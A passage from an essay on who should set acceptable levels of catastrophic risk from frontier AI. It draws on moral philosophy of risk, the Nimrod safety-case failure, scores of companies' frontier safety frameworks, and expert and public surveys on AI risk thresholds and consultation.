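Hansson and Hélène Hermansson turned this approach into seven questions for anyone planning to impose a risk, including whether the people exposed have a say in the decision, whether they have all the relevant information, and whether the decision-maker profits from their exposure. A frontier AI developer would struggle to answer these well. People who have never used its model could die in a pandemic that the model helped somebody start. They usually have no vote on the release, they can't see the redacted evidence,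 and the developer earns money from the release.

Contractualism, the moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), leads to a similar concern for each individual. An action is permissible only if some principle that nobody could reasonably reject allows it. The theory compares complaints between individuals, so small benefits to many people do not add up to outweigh one person's death. Contractualists disagree about whether to assess complaints before or after we know who the victims are.

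In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick argued for judging a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. The second is better for every child in advance, so Frick allows it, although about 1,000 children will die. Sophia Reibetanz had argued in 1998 that if we know somebody will suffer a harm, we should give that person's complaint its full weight even though we don't know who it is. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg, so her argument favours the first vaccine.

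Both views leave out losses that no individual complaint includes, such as the destruction of a whole town. In the railway case, suppose 100,000 residents each have a one in a million chance each year of dying in an accident. In one design the deaths come from separate small accidents, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one resident will die within ten years. In another design the only possible accident would kill all 100,000 together, and it has about a one in 100,000 chance of happening within ten years. The expected number of deaths is the same. If we assess complaints in advance, the designs are equally good, since each resident runs the same risk in both. If we give full weight to foreseeable victims, the first design looks worse. Yet HSE's method requires more caution about the second, and many of Slovic's respondents would also want more.

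The usual objection to giving risk-bearers priority is that a single frightened resident could stop the line. Hansson replies that his principle requires a fair exchange of risks and benefits and gives nobody a veto. Even so, risk-bearers disagree with each other. The passengers could also die in a collision, and many of them want the line to open. People also bear risks when a project doesn't go ahead. Someone with an incurable disease may be in more danger from slow medical research than from a new AI model.

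Giving priority to the people who bear the risk therefore narrows the dispute but doesn't end it. In the railway case, it excludes the shareholders, who could lose only money, and leaves the passengers and residents to settle the ranking. It narrows the dispute much less for an AI catastrophe that could kill anyone, because the developer's staff and their children also bear the risk.

### The developer as owner of the risk

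Safety engineers usually give every risk an owner, which international risk management standards define as the person or organisation with the accountability and authority to manage it. A company that builds a railway, for example, knows its signals better than anyone else and can change them. If an outsider made every safety decision, the company could blame the outsider for the result. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts see AI in a similar way: they consider general-purpose developers and governance bodies the most responsible for addressing its risks, and users and the general public the most vulnerable to them.

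However, an owner may become too comfortable with its own product. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently worked with the Ministry of Defence on a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious dangers. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as form-filling.

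A defender of ownership can answer that Haddon-Cave found a badly done safety case, and that a good owner would have looked harder. That is a fair defence of making the developer responsible for the work, but it doesn't justify letting the developer decide how much risk other people must accept. The Robens Committee, whose 1972 report shaped British workplace safety law, gave the main responsibility for reducing accidents both to those who create the risks and to those who work with them. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, and finds that government agencies in those industries commonly define the acceptable level of risk. An airline, for example, must prevent crashes but doesn't set the acceptable level of crash risk.

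AI developers have so far made many of these choices themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest at 34%. None of the companies described a process for deciding how much risk to accept.

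The limits they did state differ widely. xAI's policy on misuse refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither company stated how probable such an event would have to be before it became unacceptable. Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Under a clause like that, the most reckless developer can lower the standard for the rest. (They assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.)

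Uncertainty about the size of a risk is a poor reason to let the company that profits from it decide whether it is acceptable, even if nobody else has a good method for deciding. Scientists have not reached a stable consensus on many of the questions involved. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the planning stage determines both which stakeholders an organisation involves and how much risk it will treat as acceptable.

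### Whom anyone has asked about AI

Between September and October 2024, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford University asked 379 experts who should set limits on the risks from advanced AI. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, received answers from 166 of them, though not everyone answered every question. The questionnaire had 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the average scores for who should set the thresholds, and whose input should count:

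| Who should set thresholds | Score | Whose input should count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 | Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 | Civil society | 1.28 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 | Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 | AI companies | 1.12 |
| | | People most affected | 1.04 |
| | | The public | 0.66 |

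The experts clearly rejected giving priority to the developer's ranking. They also worried about conflicts of interest (1.54) and about companies playing down risks to stay within the limits (1.44). They most wanted to hear from academic institutions, perhaps partly because a quarter of them were academics. The public came well below both companies and the people most affected, and the gap between those two is too small to mean much.

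Some participants said the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask a random citizen how likely a model is to help a terrorist, but a much weaker reason not to ask how much risk of a terrorist attack they would accept in exchange for better medicine. Schuett and colleagues found the experts neutral (−0.02) about basing limits on the risks people seem to accept in everyday life, such as the risk of driving. That caution is sensible, because drivers choose their risk and can see most of what causes it.

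The OECD also held an online public consultation from July to October 2024. It drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey. Participants had to log in and write answers to questions such as how far thresholds based on computing power are appropriate, so someone who was simply afraid of AI would have had little to write. Eight participants recommended public consultation as a way of setting thresholds, and twelve recommended expert assessment.

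The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists the people who later discussed thresholds at the AI Action Summit in Paris. They came from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, the EU AI Office and two smaller organisations, Humane Intelligence and SaferAI. Many of them could speak about the facts, but none had been chosen to represent the population at risk.

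The companies' own policies provide for even less consultation. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they consult the public or seek guidance from regulators when deciding how much risk to accept. Eleven scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10%, for drawing on "relevant high-quality research" and information from industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public. Companies may consult people without writing it into a policy, so a score of 0% doesn't prove that a company consulted nobody. Under the reviewers' published weights, a company that went from 0% to 100% on this criterion would raise its overall score by less than one percentage point.

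The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP, 2023) has sought public input on other questions. It asked members of the public to rank their concerns about AI, and OpenAI wrote a response. The participants wanted regulation, and they cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. This suggests that many of them would have recognised *Unchecked* as their own objection and might have classed it under accountability.

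Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The second figure is more useful here because it implies that very few people want the developer's ranking to prevail unchecked.

A poll by Public First for Politico in September 2026 came closer to asking for a ranking. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer, and 37% would accept the risk to keep the lead. Neither side had a majority. In the same poll, 48% agreed with pausing the development of more advanced systems and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that month that Americans wanted to slow AI down but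 not stop it. People can favour a pause and still oppose a permanent stop, so the results depend heavily on how the question is worded.

Low political interest in AI is not evidence that people accept its danger. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters might not care, as the title says, but they might also put the price of food first because it is more urgent, or doubt that any candidate would do anything about AI.

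These answers give a direction but not a limit. The Politico question did not state how large the risk was, and a person might trade safety for a national lead at one chance in a billion but not at one in ten. That second figure is not far-fetched. In the week of the poll, two Anthropic employees put the chance that AI would destroy humanity within ten years at 10%, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Over ten years, 10% is about 1% a year. This is roughly 100,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, and their limit concerned an event that kills 1,000 people. (The 10% covers the technology as a whole, whereas a safety case covers one system, so the two figures are not direct rivals.)

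Better questions would state the danger, its probability and what people would lose by avoiding it, and then ask for reasons. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) did some of this for a less frightening use of AI. Its respondents read about generative AI handling legal conflicts, rated the risk as moderately severe but likely to affect many people, and explained the trade-off behind their decision to accept it or not. Unlike a percentage, such explanations can show whether somebody objects because of the evidence or because of their priorities.

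A citizens' assembly could go further, since its members have time to hear from experts and change their minds. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are very well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and that this work doesn't normally require them to diagnose an urgent technical problem. It gives the example of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, in which 150 randomly selected people drew up proposals for cutting emissions. Many of them later complained that the government had weakened or dropped their proposals. An assembly on AI would face the same problem if a developer could ignore the limit it set and release the model anyway.
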